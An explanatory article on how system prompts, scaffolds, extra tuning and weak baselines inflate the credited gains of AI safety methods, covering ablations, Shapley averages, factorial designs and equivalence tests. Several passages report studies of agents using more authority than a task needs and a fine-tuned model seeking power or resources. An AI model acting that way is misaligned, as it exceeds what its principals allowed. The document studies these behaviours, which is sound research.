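# How bundled prompts and scaffolds inflate the reported gains of AI safety methods

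## What it means to credit a safety gain to the wrong component

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give dangerous advice or, when using software tools, take actions nobody asked for. Researchers have many methods for making such behaviour rarer, from further training to a second program that checks the model's answers. To test a method, they usually run a model on a set of test cases with and without it, and report the difference. That difference measures the method's effect only if nothing else changed between the two runs, and often something else did. For example, the model with the method may also have been given new instructions or a second chance to answer. The method alone then gets credit for a gain that came from the whole package.

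Tu and Tu (2026) took care to avoid this mistake, so their experiment makes it easy to see. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, they trained a small language model to use no more authority than a task requires, for example by not reading unrelated records or editing files outside the job. One of their tests, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in which a modest tool would be enough but fails temporarily, and a more powerful tool is also available. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model takes the more powerful tool, so lower is better. They tested the model before and after training, each time with both the benchmark's default instructions and instructions that told it to pay attention to its privileges.

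| | Default prompt | Privilege-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.2% | 41.2% |
| Trained model | 45.0% | 37.9% |

Suppose the experiment had included only two of its four conditions, the untrained model with the default prompt and the trained model with the new one. The rate of misuse of authority falls from 45.2% to 37.9% between them, and the training could easily have been credited with the whole drop of about seven percentage points. But the training alone changed the rate by only 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the prompt alone changed it by 4.0. The training did help when combined with the new prompt, where the trained model did better than the untrained one in a net 18 of the 544 scenarios. The training and the prompt therefore achieved more together than the sum of their separate effects.

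### The vocabulary of a model evaluation

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output. The grader may be code, a person or another language model. Because a model's outputs vary between runs, evaluators often run each task several times.

A safety intervention, or method, is a change meant to make a model behave more safely, such as a training procedure, an edit to the model's internal activations or an added check. The baseline is the condition researchers compare the method against to measure its gain. In the two-condition version of Tu and Tu's experiment, the baseline is the untrained model with the default prompt. The bundle is the method together with everything else that changed with it, here the training plus the privilege-aware prompt. An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces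 one component to see what it contributed. Running the trained model without the privilege-aware prompt is an ablation that shows how much of the gain depends on that prompt.

System prompts and scaffolds are two common kinds of packaging. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts one at the start of every conversation in its own apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, this text supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. A scaffold is the program around a model that controls what the model sees, how often it runs and what happens to its outputs.

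Definitions of a scaffold differ. The glossary of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines it as additional software that helps process a model's inputs and outputs "while leaving the model itself unchanged". *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines it more widely, as any method that structures the calls to an AI system in pursuit of goals, including extra prompts as well as memory, tools and planning. On the wider definition, a system prompt is part of the scaffold. Both the prompt and the surrounding program can change a model's measured behaviour without changing the model, but for tracing credit it is better to keep the two apart, since a researcher can change either one without the other.

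### Five places where something extra can enter

1. Instructions at training time. Tu and Tu trained their model under a long prompt full of reminders about least privilege, so some of what it learned could have been obedience to that particular prompt.
2. Instructions at test time. When Meta's researchers, in *Llama 2* (2023), asked people to compare their chat model with ChatGPT, taking a safety-minded system prompt away from ChatGPT raised Llama 2-Chat's win rate from 36% to 44%.
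3. Extra model calls. A model that answers acceptably three times in four will produce at least one acceptable answer in three independent tries about 98% of the time, so a method that samples three answers and keeps one has room to improve that a single-answer baseline lacks.
4. Answer format and scoring. On FORTIS, another benchmark of excess authority, the untrained model left many more answers blank or unreadable to the grader, and Tu and Tu therefore compared the models only on the 1,250 of 1,543 items that every model had answered legibly.
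5. Tuning and decoding settings. Tu and Tu ran their training three times from different random starting points, got safe-success rates of 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3%, and took the best run forward to the full evaluation.

The Llama 2 example is the odd one, because nothing about Llama 2 changed. The eight points came entirely from the other side of the comparison. Researchers can inflate a gain without touching their method at all, simply by leaving the baseline badly equipped. (In its main comparison Meta gave ChatGPT the same prompt as its own model, which was the less flattering choice.)

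Choosing among training runs can also inflate a gain. Tu and Tu chose the best of three runs using 206 tasks on which the untrained model reached 61.7%. The best run gained 36 points and the other two about 24. Training helped in all three runs, but roughly a third of the best run's gain on those tasks depended on the choice. Those tasks were also a subset of the 500 in Tu and Tu's main comparison. An untrained baseline gets no such advantage unless the researchers give it a comparable choice, for instance among several prompts.

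Decoding settings get less attention, perhaps because they seem like routine technical details. The best known is temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of each next word. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* compared popular programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question test, and found default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0, along with differently worded questions and different system prompts. Two laboratories can therefore report scores on the same benchmark after running rather different experiments.

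Such a difference may not matter. When Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, varied the prompt and temperature for one open model on that test, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the test has too few questions to distinguish that spread from noise. The group found much larger effects on tests in which the model acts as an agent through a scaffold. An uncontrolled difference is a possible explanation of a gain, but someone still has to run an experiment to find out whether it is the actual one.

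### "This system is safer" and "this method makes it safer"

These two statements sound alike, and a writer can easily slip from one to the other within an abstract. The first is about a system, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as one or more AI models integrated with other components, such as a chat interface. Anthropic likewise notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together. Comparing a bundle with a bare baseline provides good evidence for a claim about a system. If a company plans to ship Tu and Tu's trained model with the privilege-aware prompt attached, the relevant ToolPrivBench figure is 37.9%, and the company has no pressing need to know which component produced it.

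"This method makes it safer" is a causal claim. It means that adding the method improves behaviour when everything else is held fixed. Woods (2018), in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, explains that researchers who publish a win over earlier results imply that the paper's innovation caused the difference in performance and would probably help on similar tasks too. When the innovation is tested as part of a bundle, the cause of the difference is unclear. There is then little basis for expecting a gain on other tasks, because nobody knows which part of the bundle to carry over.

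Tu and Tu's main comparison provides the kind of evidence the stronger claim needs. They tested the trained and untrained models on their own 500 tasks, with the same system prompt, tools and graders. Safe success, which requires the model to finish the task without exceeding its authority, rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. The prompt cannot explain that gap, since both models had it. Choosing the best run still inflates the gain, but it could hardly account for all of it.

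Identifying which component caused a safety gain matters because methods are usually reused without the prompts and scaffolds they were tested with. For instance, Anthropic's updates to the system prompt in its apps do not apply to the Claude API, so outside developers who build Claude into their products run the same model under instructions that Anthropic did not write. Meta later stopped supplying its Llama 2 prompt by default to reduce refusals of harmless requests. A safety score measured with a model and prompt together does not apply to the model once the prompt is removed.

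Going by the table, a developer who uses Tu and Tu's trained model without the prompt should expect almost no gain on tasks like those in ToolPrivBench. Copying the prompt and skipping the training gains four points without generating the 12,000 sample attempts at tasks that each of Tu and Tu's training runs required.

Whether training works without the prompt can also depend on where the model is tested. On the 206-task subset of their own tests, Tu and Tu removed the least-privilege wording from the prompt, and the trained model's safe success stayed at 97.6%. With a one-line prompt it was 97.4%. The narrower count of excess-authority events roughly doubled, from 0.7% to 1.5%, though both figures are small. So without the instructions, the training still worked in the environment where the model had learned, but it had no measurable effect on ToolPrivBench. Tu and Tu suggest, plausibly,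 that the model needs explicit rules before it applies what it has learned to an unfamiliar interface.

Misplaced credit also does harm when people combine methods or scale them up. Two training methods, each tested with its own careful safety instruction, might each appear to add five points. If the instruction produced most of the gain both times, a developer who combines the methods under one instruction will gain not much more than five points, instead of the expected ten. A laboratory that credits the training will pay for more of it, when an afternoon spent improving the instruction's wording might have produced a larger gain.

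### The complaint in modern machine learning

The critique in its current form goes back to *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018), an essay written for a debate workshop at one of the field's main conferences. Lipton and Steinhardt listed "failure to identify the sources of empirical gains" as one of four bad habits in machine learning papers. They were writing about machine learning papers in general, not safety, and criticized those that propose several changes at once and report a better score without running ablations to test each change separately. Sometimes only one change is responsible for the improvement, but readers come away believing that all of them are necessary. Skipping the ablations also makes the researchers seem to have done more work than their colleagues when they have done less.

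Lipton and Steinhardt partly blamed peer review for misattributed gains, because it rewards technical novelty. Progress often comes from more routine work, such as cleaning the data or tuning more thoroughly, but researchers who want to publish have reason to emphasize a new architecture and leave the tuning to an appendix. They pointed to published gains that researchers had credited to network design but that came from better tuning. They suggested that reviewers ask themselves whether they would have accepted a paper if the authors had done a worse job. They argued that a paper reporting one simple idea that worked and two that failed deserves a better reception than one that combines all three without ablations and reports the same improvement.

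They did not claim to have discovered the problem, and they admitted to some of the four habits themselves. They cited earlier work, including a 2009 study of search-engine research by Timothy Armstrong and co-authors, who found that many papers reported improvements over the same weak baselines, but that these improvements added up to little over time.

Lipton and Steinhardt also wrote that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it can require more computing power than a group has. The strongest counterexample to their own standard was the 2012 image-recognition paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, which helped set off the deep learning boom. It introduced several techniques without ablations, and later work found several of them unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt conceded that, with results so large and experiments so expensive, the ablations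 were perhaps not worth making the field wait.

That defence works because the important claim in 2012 was about a whole system. The network recognised images far better than its rivals, and anyone could confirm this without knowing which trick was responsible. The defence is weaker for a safety method, because people who adopt one usually want to use it in a system its inventors never tested.

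## How to divide credit among the parts of a bundle

Lipton and Steinhardt wanted researchers to run ablations, but a bundle allows several ablations, and the same component can score well in one and badly in another. For example, a laboratory might try to reduce its model's harmful answers by training it further and adding a safety instruction to the system prompt. It might then test the model on a set of harmful requests with both changes, with each change alone, and with neither.

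| Harmful answers (invented) | No safety prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 40% | 12% |
| Safety training | 18% | 8% |

The bundle lowers the rate from 40% to 8%, a gain of 32 percentage points. The laboratory could credit the training with 22, 13 or 4 of those points and justify each number with the same table.

### Three scores for one component

We write h for the rate of harmful answers, P for the prompt and T for the training. With the prompt alone, the rate h(P) is 12%.

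Add-one-in measures what a component does when researchers add it to the bare model:

add-one-in(T) = h(neither) − h(T) = 40 − 18 = 22 points

Leave-one-out measures what the full bundle loses when researchers take the component away:

leave-one-out(T) = h(P) − h(both) = 12 − 8 = 4 points

The Shapley average is the component's mean contribution over every order in which researchers could assemble the bundle. Two components allow two orders. Training contributes 22 points if it goes in first and 4 if it goes in second:

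Shapley(T) = (22 + 4) / 2 = 13 points

| Points of credit | Add-one-in | Leave-one-out | Shapley average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 22 | 4 | 13 |
| Prompt | 28 | 10 | 19 |
| Sum | 50 | 14 | 32 |

Only the Shapley column adds up to the 32 points that the bundle gained. Add-one-in gives out 50 points of credit, and leave-one-out gives out 14. The discrepancy comes from the interaction, the extent to which one component's effect depends on whether the other is present:

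interaction = [h(P) − h(both)] − [h(neither) − h(T)] = 4 − 22 = −18 points

The same calculation for the prompt, 10 − 28, also gives −18. If the interaction were zero, all three scores would agree and it would not matter which ablation the laboratory ran.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the average in 1953 as a rule for fair division in cooperative games, as *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) recounts. It is the only rule that meets four conditions, which *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) lists as efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom. The credits must sum to the total gain. Two components that always make the same difference must get the same credit, and a component that never makes a difference must get none. And if researchers add together the scores from two tests, the credits must add up in the same way. For n components the formula is

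Shapley(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the gain from a set S of components, |S| is the number of components in it, and the sum runs over every set that lacks component i.

The 13-point average divides credit fairly, but it is not necessarily the right number for a decision. A developer who already uses a good safety prompt can expect 4 points from the training, and one without such a prompt can expect 22, so neither gets the average. The average is a reasonable summary when the next user's setup is unknown, but even then, using it means assuming that every order of adding the parts is equally likely.

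Leave-one-out is common in studies of AI agents, and researchers often describe its results too broadly. *PublicAgent* (2025), for instance, removed one agent at a time from a team of four that analyses public data, and said that this "isolates each agent's contribution". The test measured only each agent's contribution when the other three are present.

### Overlapping components and components that need each other

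Suppose the prompt alone and the training alone each cut harmful answers from 40% to 8%, and the two together did no better. Removing either one would change nothing, so leave-one-out would give both a score of zero. A researcher who trusted those scores might remove both and return to 40%. A developer may want this redundancy, since the training would still work if an attacker got the model to ignore its prompt.

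Synergy produces the opposite mistake. If harmful answers stayed at 40% with either component alone and fell to 8% only with both, add-one-in would give each component no credit, while leave-one-out would credit each with all 32 points. Tu and Tu's results on ToolPrivBench suggest some synergy, since their training scores 0.2 points by add-one-in but 3.3 by leave-one-out, an interaction of +3.1 points.

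Two components can have a negative interaction even if they do different jobs, because the harmful-answer rate cannot fall below zero. In the invented example, the prompt's 28-point gain leaves a rate of 12%, so no training method could remove another 22 points, because that would bring the rate to −10%.

Statisticians often deal with this by switching to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which has no floor or ceiling. The four rates become −0.41 with neither component, −1.99 with the prompt, −1.52 with training and −2.44 with both. Training lowers the log-odds by 1.11 on its own and by 0.45 when the prompt is present. The interaction is therefore smaller on this scale but still present, since the prompt reduces training's effect by about 60%, compared with 82% in percentage points. If training had kept its full effect, the bundle would have reached 4.3% harmful answers instead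 of 8%.

The scale matters more in some cases than in others. In one experiment, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether it would seek more resources or power than a task needs. Compared with training on correct advice alone, training on entirely harmful advice lowered the share of acceptable answers by 12 percentage points when the model reasoned first and by 43 when it answered directly.

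That interaction looks huge partly because, with reasoning on, the model started at 96.6%, close to the ceiling. In log-odds, Kaplan's rates give drops of 1.65 and 2.18, which are fairly close. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the drops were about 1 and 30 points, or roughly 0.3 and 1.7 in log-odds, so in that case the interaction is large on both scales. Kaplan likewise concludes that the ceiling explains only part of the difference. Researchers who report an interaction between safety components should give it in both percentage points and log-odds, or at least print all four rates so readers can convert them.

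### Scoring the sentences of a prompt

A prompt is a bundle too, and researchers can run the same two tests on its sentences. Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026), in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, did this for five scenarios, including one in which a user asks the model to confirm the last four digits of a client's Social Security number. For each scenario they wrote one acceptable reply and one violating reply. They then calculated a margin of safety for a prompt x:

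M(x) = log p(acceptable reply | x) − log p(violating reply | x)

Here log p is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the reply. A positive margin means that the model finds the acceptable reply more likely. With x₀ for the bare task prompt, their two scores for a sentence s are

leave-one-out(s) = M(x without s) − M(x)

add-one-in(s) = M(x₀ with s) − M(x₀)

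The signs are easy to misread. Tang and colleagues subtract the full prompt's margin from the reduced prompt's, so a positive leave-one-out score marks a sentence that makes the prompt riskier, while a positive add-one-in score marks a protective one. (In the invented example, both scores are positive when a component helps.)

In the Social Security scenario, most sentences had the same direction of effect in both tests. Sentences that added urgency or demanded evidence were harmful, and a sentence guarding personal information was protective. The exception was a sentence labelled "Conflicts", which was mildly protective inside the full prompt but harmful on its own, so an engineer who ran only the add-one-in test would have deleted it. Tang and colleagues read the difference as an interaction, in which the sentence offsets pressure from other parts of the prompt.

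They then repaired the prompt by deleting the urgent sentence, adding a policy statement and reinforcing the guards. The margin rose by 14.41, which by their interpretation multiplies the average per-token odds in favour of the acceptable reply by nearly two million. It is hard to know what that means for users, because the margin compares two prewritten replies and can grow enormously without changing what the model writes. The experiment also used only one model, with about a billion parameters. It is a good demonstration of how to run the two tests on a prompt, but weak evidence about how much any sentence changes behaviour.

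### What five components cost

The number of possible contexts grows quickly as components are added. With five components, leave-one-out tests the full bundle and five versions that each lack one part, for a total of 6 arms (experimental conditions). Add-one-in also needs 6, and running both takes 12. A full factorial design, which tests every combination, needs 2⁵ = 32.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components, each a block of text in an agent's system prompt. The main test was 100 questions that require facts from several sources, scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, F1 rose from 0.047 with no components to 0.210 with all five. Liu published the Shapley averages and the score for every combination, and the other two columns below are calculated from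 those scores.

| Component | Add-one-in | Leave-one-out | Shapley average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

Structured reasoning has a lower Shapley average than either of its other scores. It helped both the bare model and the full bundle, but it had little effect or did some harm in many of the combinations in between, which the two smaller ablations don't test. Memory appears to help alone and hurt in the full bundle, but that finding is shaky. When Liu repeated some of the arms with ten random seeds, the full bundle averaged 0.177 and the bundle without memory 0.170, so memory's leave-one-out score moved from −0.044 to +0.007.

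Tool use has the largest effect in every column, partly because the block of text that gave the agent its tools also told it how to submit an answer. Arms without tools therefore had no submission procedure. Liu acknowledges that the tool-use score reflects both the tools and the submission instructions. Even a factorial experiment that tests every combination of components cannot separate the effects of things bundled within a single component.

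A full factorial is less wasteful than its 32 arms suggest. *Optimizing cognitive-behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorder* is a protocol for a clinical trial with four treatment components and 16 conditions. To estimate one component's average effect, the researchers compare all the conditions that include it with all those that do not, rather than treating the trial as a 16-arm comparison, so every participant counts towards every estimate. Another protocol, *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum*, reports that testing five components would require 512 participants in a factorial experiment and 2,560 in five separate experiments.

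The same arithmetic applies to test items. Suppose a laboratory can collect about 3,000 model answers to test a bundle of five components. Leave-one-out uses 500 answers per arm, so it compares 500 answers with 500 for each component. A full factorial uses about 94 fresh requests per arm and compares about 1,500 answers with 1,500 for each component. Its estimate is more precise, but it is an average over the 16 combinations of the other components and may not match the effect in any of them.

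The compute needed depends on what the components are. Prompts and added checks can be turned on or off without retraining. If only one of the five components is a training procedure, two models are enough for all 32 arms, but if three are, the laboratory has to train seven versions besides the original.

### What a half fraction gives up

Researchers can halve the number of arms with a fractional factorial design, which tests only a chosen subset of the combinations. Five components then need 16 arms instead of 32. The subset is usually either all the combinations with an odd number of components or all those with an even number.

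Testing only a fraction of the combinations confounds some effects, so researchers cannot separate them. In the usual half-fraction design for five components, each component's average effect is confounded with the interaction among the other four, and each two-way interaction is confounded with the interaction among the remaining three. Watkins and Newbold (2020), in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, note that researchers who use fractions must therefore assume that the higher-order interactions are negligible.

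That assumption is not always safe. The largest interaction Liu found was among tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, although the estimate was exploratory and its interval nearly reached zero. In a half fraction, it could not have been separated from an interaction between planning and memory. A badly chosen half is worse. In a 16-run example from the lecture notes *Fractional factorial designs*, two pairs of factors have the same pattern of pluses and minuses, so no analysis could separate their two-way interactions.

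The usual half also has a drawback that matters especially for safety claims. No two of its arms differ by exactly one component, so it allows no direct leave-one-out or add-one-in comparison. With five components, it cannot include both the bare model and the full bundle, so the bundle's total gain must be estimated with a statistical model. The 16-condition trial described in *Multiphase optimization of a multicomponent intervention for informal dementia caregivers*, for example, has no usual-care group.

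In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a half fraction to study four additions to a coding agent, with 8 arms instead of 16. They chose this design because one-at-a-time ablation can miss parts that help only in combination. However, their half fraction cannot distinguish an interaction between document search and the final validity check from one between the agent's memory and its validation tool. It did show clearly enough that document search lowered scores on the easier tasks, with an average effect of −0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other three additions had effects close to zero. They also ran an extra arm with only those three additions switched on, which is a sensible supplement to any fraction because it adds only one arm.

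### How many test items a small difference needs

The 4-point leave-one-out score for training compares 12% harmful answers with 8%. For n independent requests per arm, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of requests to another, is

SE = √[ (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) / n ]

| Requests per arm | Standard error | 95% interval for the 4-point difference | Chance of detecting it |
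|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 points | −1.9 to 9.9 | 27% |
| 500 | 1.9 points | 0.3 to 7.7 | 56% |

With 200 requests per arm, the confidence interval around an observed 4-point difference includes zero, and the experiment would miss a true 4-point effect about three times in four. With 500 per arm, the same observed difference is just significant, but a repeat of the experiment would detect a true 4-point effect only slightly more than half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 880 requests per arm.

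By contrast, 200 requests are enough to clearly detect the whole bundle's 32-point gain, which has a 95% interval of about 24 to 40 points. A paper can therefore use more than enough requests to establish its headline result but far too few for the ablations meant to explain it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends making the estimate more precise by giving both arms the same questions and analysing the difference question by question. This helps because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If the correlation between the two arms in the invented example were 0.5, the standard errors would fall to 2.1 points with 200 requests and 1.3 points with 500. The 200-request test would still fall just short of statistical significance, but the 500-request test would detect the effect 84% of the time.

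Asking each question several times also helps. In one of Miller's worked examples, with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Adding reworded versions of the same request helps less than it appears to, because related questions are not independent evidence. Miller found that accounting for this could triple the standard error.

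Real safety tests often have too few requests to detect small changes reliably. Kaplan defines the smallest reliably detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of detection. By that rule, the smallest detectable change is 11 to 23 points for Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests. For the invented tests, it is 8.4 points with 200 requests per arm and 5.3 with 500.

Running many ablations creates the opposite risk. Five independent tests of useless components, each at the usual 5% threshold, have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing model evaluations, re-analysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

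### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

People over-interpreted a well-known ablation in psychotherapy research. Watkins and Newbold describe a trial in which Jacobson and colleagues gave depressed patients either full cognitive-behavioural therapy, a version with one part removed, or only its simplest part, behavioural activation. The three groups did not differ significantly. Some observers concluded that behavioural activation was enough on its own, but each group had only about 50 patients, and by one estimate a trial would need 274 per group to detect the smallest clinically important difference. Because every group received behavioural activation, the trial could not show whether that part worked.

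The invented laboratory could easily make the same mistake. After testing 200 requests per arm, it could truthfully write that training made no significant difference once the prompt was in place. But the data would be compatible with a 9.9-point effect, which would remove most of the harmful answers that remained with the prompt, and even the estimated 4-point effect would remove a third of them.

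To show that a component does next to nothing, researchers need an equivalence test. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the standard version, which consists of two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as negligible. They then test separately whether the data rule out a true difference above the upper margin and one below the lower margin. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, they can call the results with and without the component equivalent within that margin. In practice, they can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

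The 200-request experiment gives a 90% interval from −0.9 to 8.9 points. This interval includes zero and extends beyond the equivalence margin of ±5 points, so the experiment establishes neither a difference nor equivalence, and the laboratory should report the result as inconclusive. With 500 requests, the interval is 0.9 to 7.1, so training has a detectable effect that may or may not exceed 5 points.

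No formula gives the equivalence margin, so researchers have to choose it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises basing it on the smallest effect worth caring about. Researchers should set it before they see the data, since otherwise they can widen it until the test succeeds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a large experiment on scaffolds, fixed a margin of ±2 points in advance. A margin that narrow requires a large sample. If about 10% of answers are harmful and a component has no effect, an unpaired experiment needs roughly 3,900 requests per arm for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 2 points.

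A finding of equivalence also applies only to the context in which researchers tested it. With reasoning on, Kaplan's model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful was equivalent to within 3 points to the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the two models differed by 30 points.

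## Repeat experiments that tuned the older method as carefully as the new one

Even a complete set of ablations can leave out the effort researchers put into choosing settings, which is also part of the bundle. Anyone training a language model has to choose a learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's parameters), a batch size (how many examples are used per step) and a number of passes through the data. Researchers developing a new method usually try many combinations of these settings, but they may copy a single combination from an earlier paper for the older method they compare it with.

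Suppose two training methods are equally good. With either one, the rate of harmful answers averages 15% across the settings a researcher might reasonably try, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the rates follow a bell curve, the best result a researcher can expect depends on the tuning budget, the number of settings tried:

| Settings tried | Expected lowest rate of harmful answers (invented) |
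|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% |
| 5 | 11.5% |
| 20 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 7.5% |

A lab that tries 20 settings for the new method and one for the old would expect to report a gain of 5.6 points, even though the new method adds nothing. If it tried five settings for the old method, the false gain would shrink to 2.1 points.

Part of such a gain may be luck, because the setting that did best on one set of requests will tend to do a little worse on another. Testing the chosen models on fresh requests removes that part. But if some settings really are better than others, the rest of the gain will survive fresh requests, significance tests and exact replication. In that case, the model with the new method really is safer than the one with the old method, and the only mistake is to credit the method rather than the extra tuning.

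### The older fields where this first came to light

*On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) examined five years of recommender-system papers that predicted film ratings on MovieLens 10M, a public dataset. The papers reported steady progress over matrix factorization, an older technique that describes each user and each film with a list of numbers and combines the lists to predict a rating. The previously reported error for the Bayesian version of this technique was 0.8197. When Rendle and colleagues set this version up carefully, the error fell to 0.7633, just below the 0.7634 of the best newer method.

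Researchers proposing the newer methods had followed accepted practice. The data were public, the test procedure was simple and well documented, and many papers gave standard deviations showing that their gains were statistically significant. One paper's standard deviation for the Bayesian baseline was only 0.0004. But as Rendle and colleagues explain, a standard deviation measures only how much results vary within one setup, so it cannot show that the setup is poor. They suspect that searches over settings often failed too, because the searches covered the wrong range or left out details that only an experienced user would think to change.

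Rendle and colleagues contrast this with the Netflix Prize, a competition that rewarded accurate predictions however a team achieved them. Competitors kept re-running plain matrix factorization, and its reported error on one of the contest's test sets fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985, a larger improvement than the prize-winning entries made between 2007 and 2008. Academics get little reward for improving an old method's results. Rendle and colleagues concede that the newer methods might also improve with more tuning, so their results do not show that matrix factorization is better.

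A year later, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim reached a similar conclusion in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, and papers in the field had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave and co-authors trained old and new methods under the same conditions, searched for good settings for each, and found that the real improvement was marginal at best.

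### Preference training with a shared recipe

Preference training is closer to AI safety, since laboratories use it to make models less harmful as well as more helpful. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the model on these pairs without first building a separate model to score responses. Researchers have since proposed many variants, often claiming theirs was better. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2026), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues compared DPO with seven variants under one training recipe.

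The variants differ in their loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. DPO first gives each response y to a prompt x a score:

r(y) = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to the response, and π_ref is the probability that it assigned before preference training began. The loss is then

L(DPO) = −log σ( β [ r(chosen) − r(rejected) ] )

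where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's. The parameter β controls how much a given gap counts, and therefore how soon the model stops benefiting from widening it.

Two of the variants, ORPO and ASFT, replace this score with the log-odds of the response, log [ π / (1 − π) ], and need no reference model. ORPO compares the two scores by subtracting one from the other, as DPO does. ASFT instead treats each response separately:

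L(ASFT) = −log σ( r(chosen) ) − log σ( −r(rejected) )

Gorbatovski and colleagues call losses like DPO's and ORPO's pairwise and losses like ASFT's pointwise. Suppose the chosen response scores 5 and the rejected one 3. With β set to 1, the pairwise loss is 0.13 and the pointwise loss is 3.06. If training lowers both scores by 4, to 1 and −1, the pairwise loss stays at 0.13 because the gap between the scores has not changed. The pointwise loss falls to 0.63, even though the model separates the two responses no better than before.

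The published versions of ORPO and ASFT differed from DPO in more than the score. DPO normally starts from a model already trained to imitate good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). ORPO and ASFT combined SFT and preference training in one stage by adding an SFT term to the loss, and they had no β to tune. Comparing published ORPO with DPO therefore could not isolate the effect of the score.

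Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every variant a separate SFT stage and removed the extra term from ORPO and ASFT. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and, on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, measured how often a judge model preferred its answers to a reference model's, after adjusting for answer length.

| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, as published | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| Separate SFT stage, SFT term kept | 13.4% | 11.4% |
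| Separate SFT stage, SFT term removed | 24.1% | 16.4% |

DPO scored 23.4%, so ORPO went from almost nine points behind DPO to level with it. Here the packaging had made the newer method look worse than it was. The middle row shows why one ablation would not have been enough, because a researcher who only added the separate stage would have concluded that it was slightly harmful.

In a further experiment with the same model and more SFT data, adding β and tuning it also raised the win rate, by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT over each method's best result at β = 1.

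For the final comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each variant, usually with four learning rates. The searches were only roughly equal. On the 8B model, they tried only one learning rate for SimPO, another pairwise variant. On the Llama models, they left out the lowest rate for DPO and IPO because results had been getting worse as the rate fell. Fair comparison on this scale takes a lot of compute, and the whole study used about 651 GPU-days.

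After this tuning, the choice between DPO's score and the log-odds made no consistent difference, but the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses did. On ArenaHard, a harder benchmark, the four pairwise variants of the 8B model won between 19.0% and 21.5% of comparisons, and the four pointwise variants won between 13.5% and 17.3%. ORPO, which is pairwise, and ASFT, which is pointwise, use the same log-odds score, but ORPO won 20.9% and ASFT 13.5%.

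On the 8B model, the four methods predicted to win all beat the other four. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so a random split would produce this result with probability 1 in 70. Gorbatovski and colleagues report this as a p-value of 0.014, the lowest this test can give. The same four methods also beat the others on Mistral 7B, a model from another family.

Their most direct evidence comes from a mathematics experiment in which they put a score from another method, AlphaPO, into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% correct and the pointwise version 29.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was only 0.2 points. Results were also mixed for a 3-billion-parameter model on instruction-following, and on an easy summarization task, seven of the eight variants won more than 90% of comparisons.

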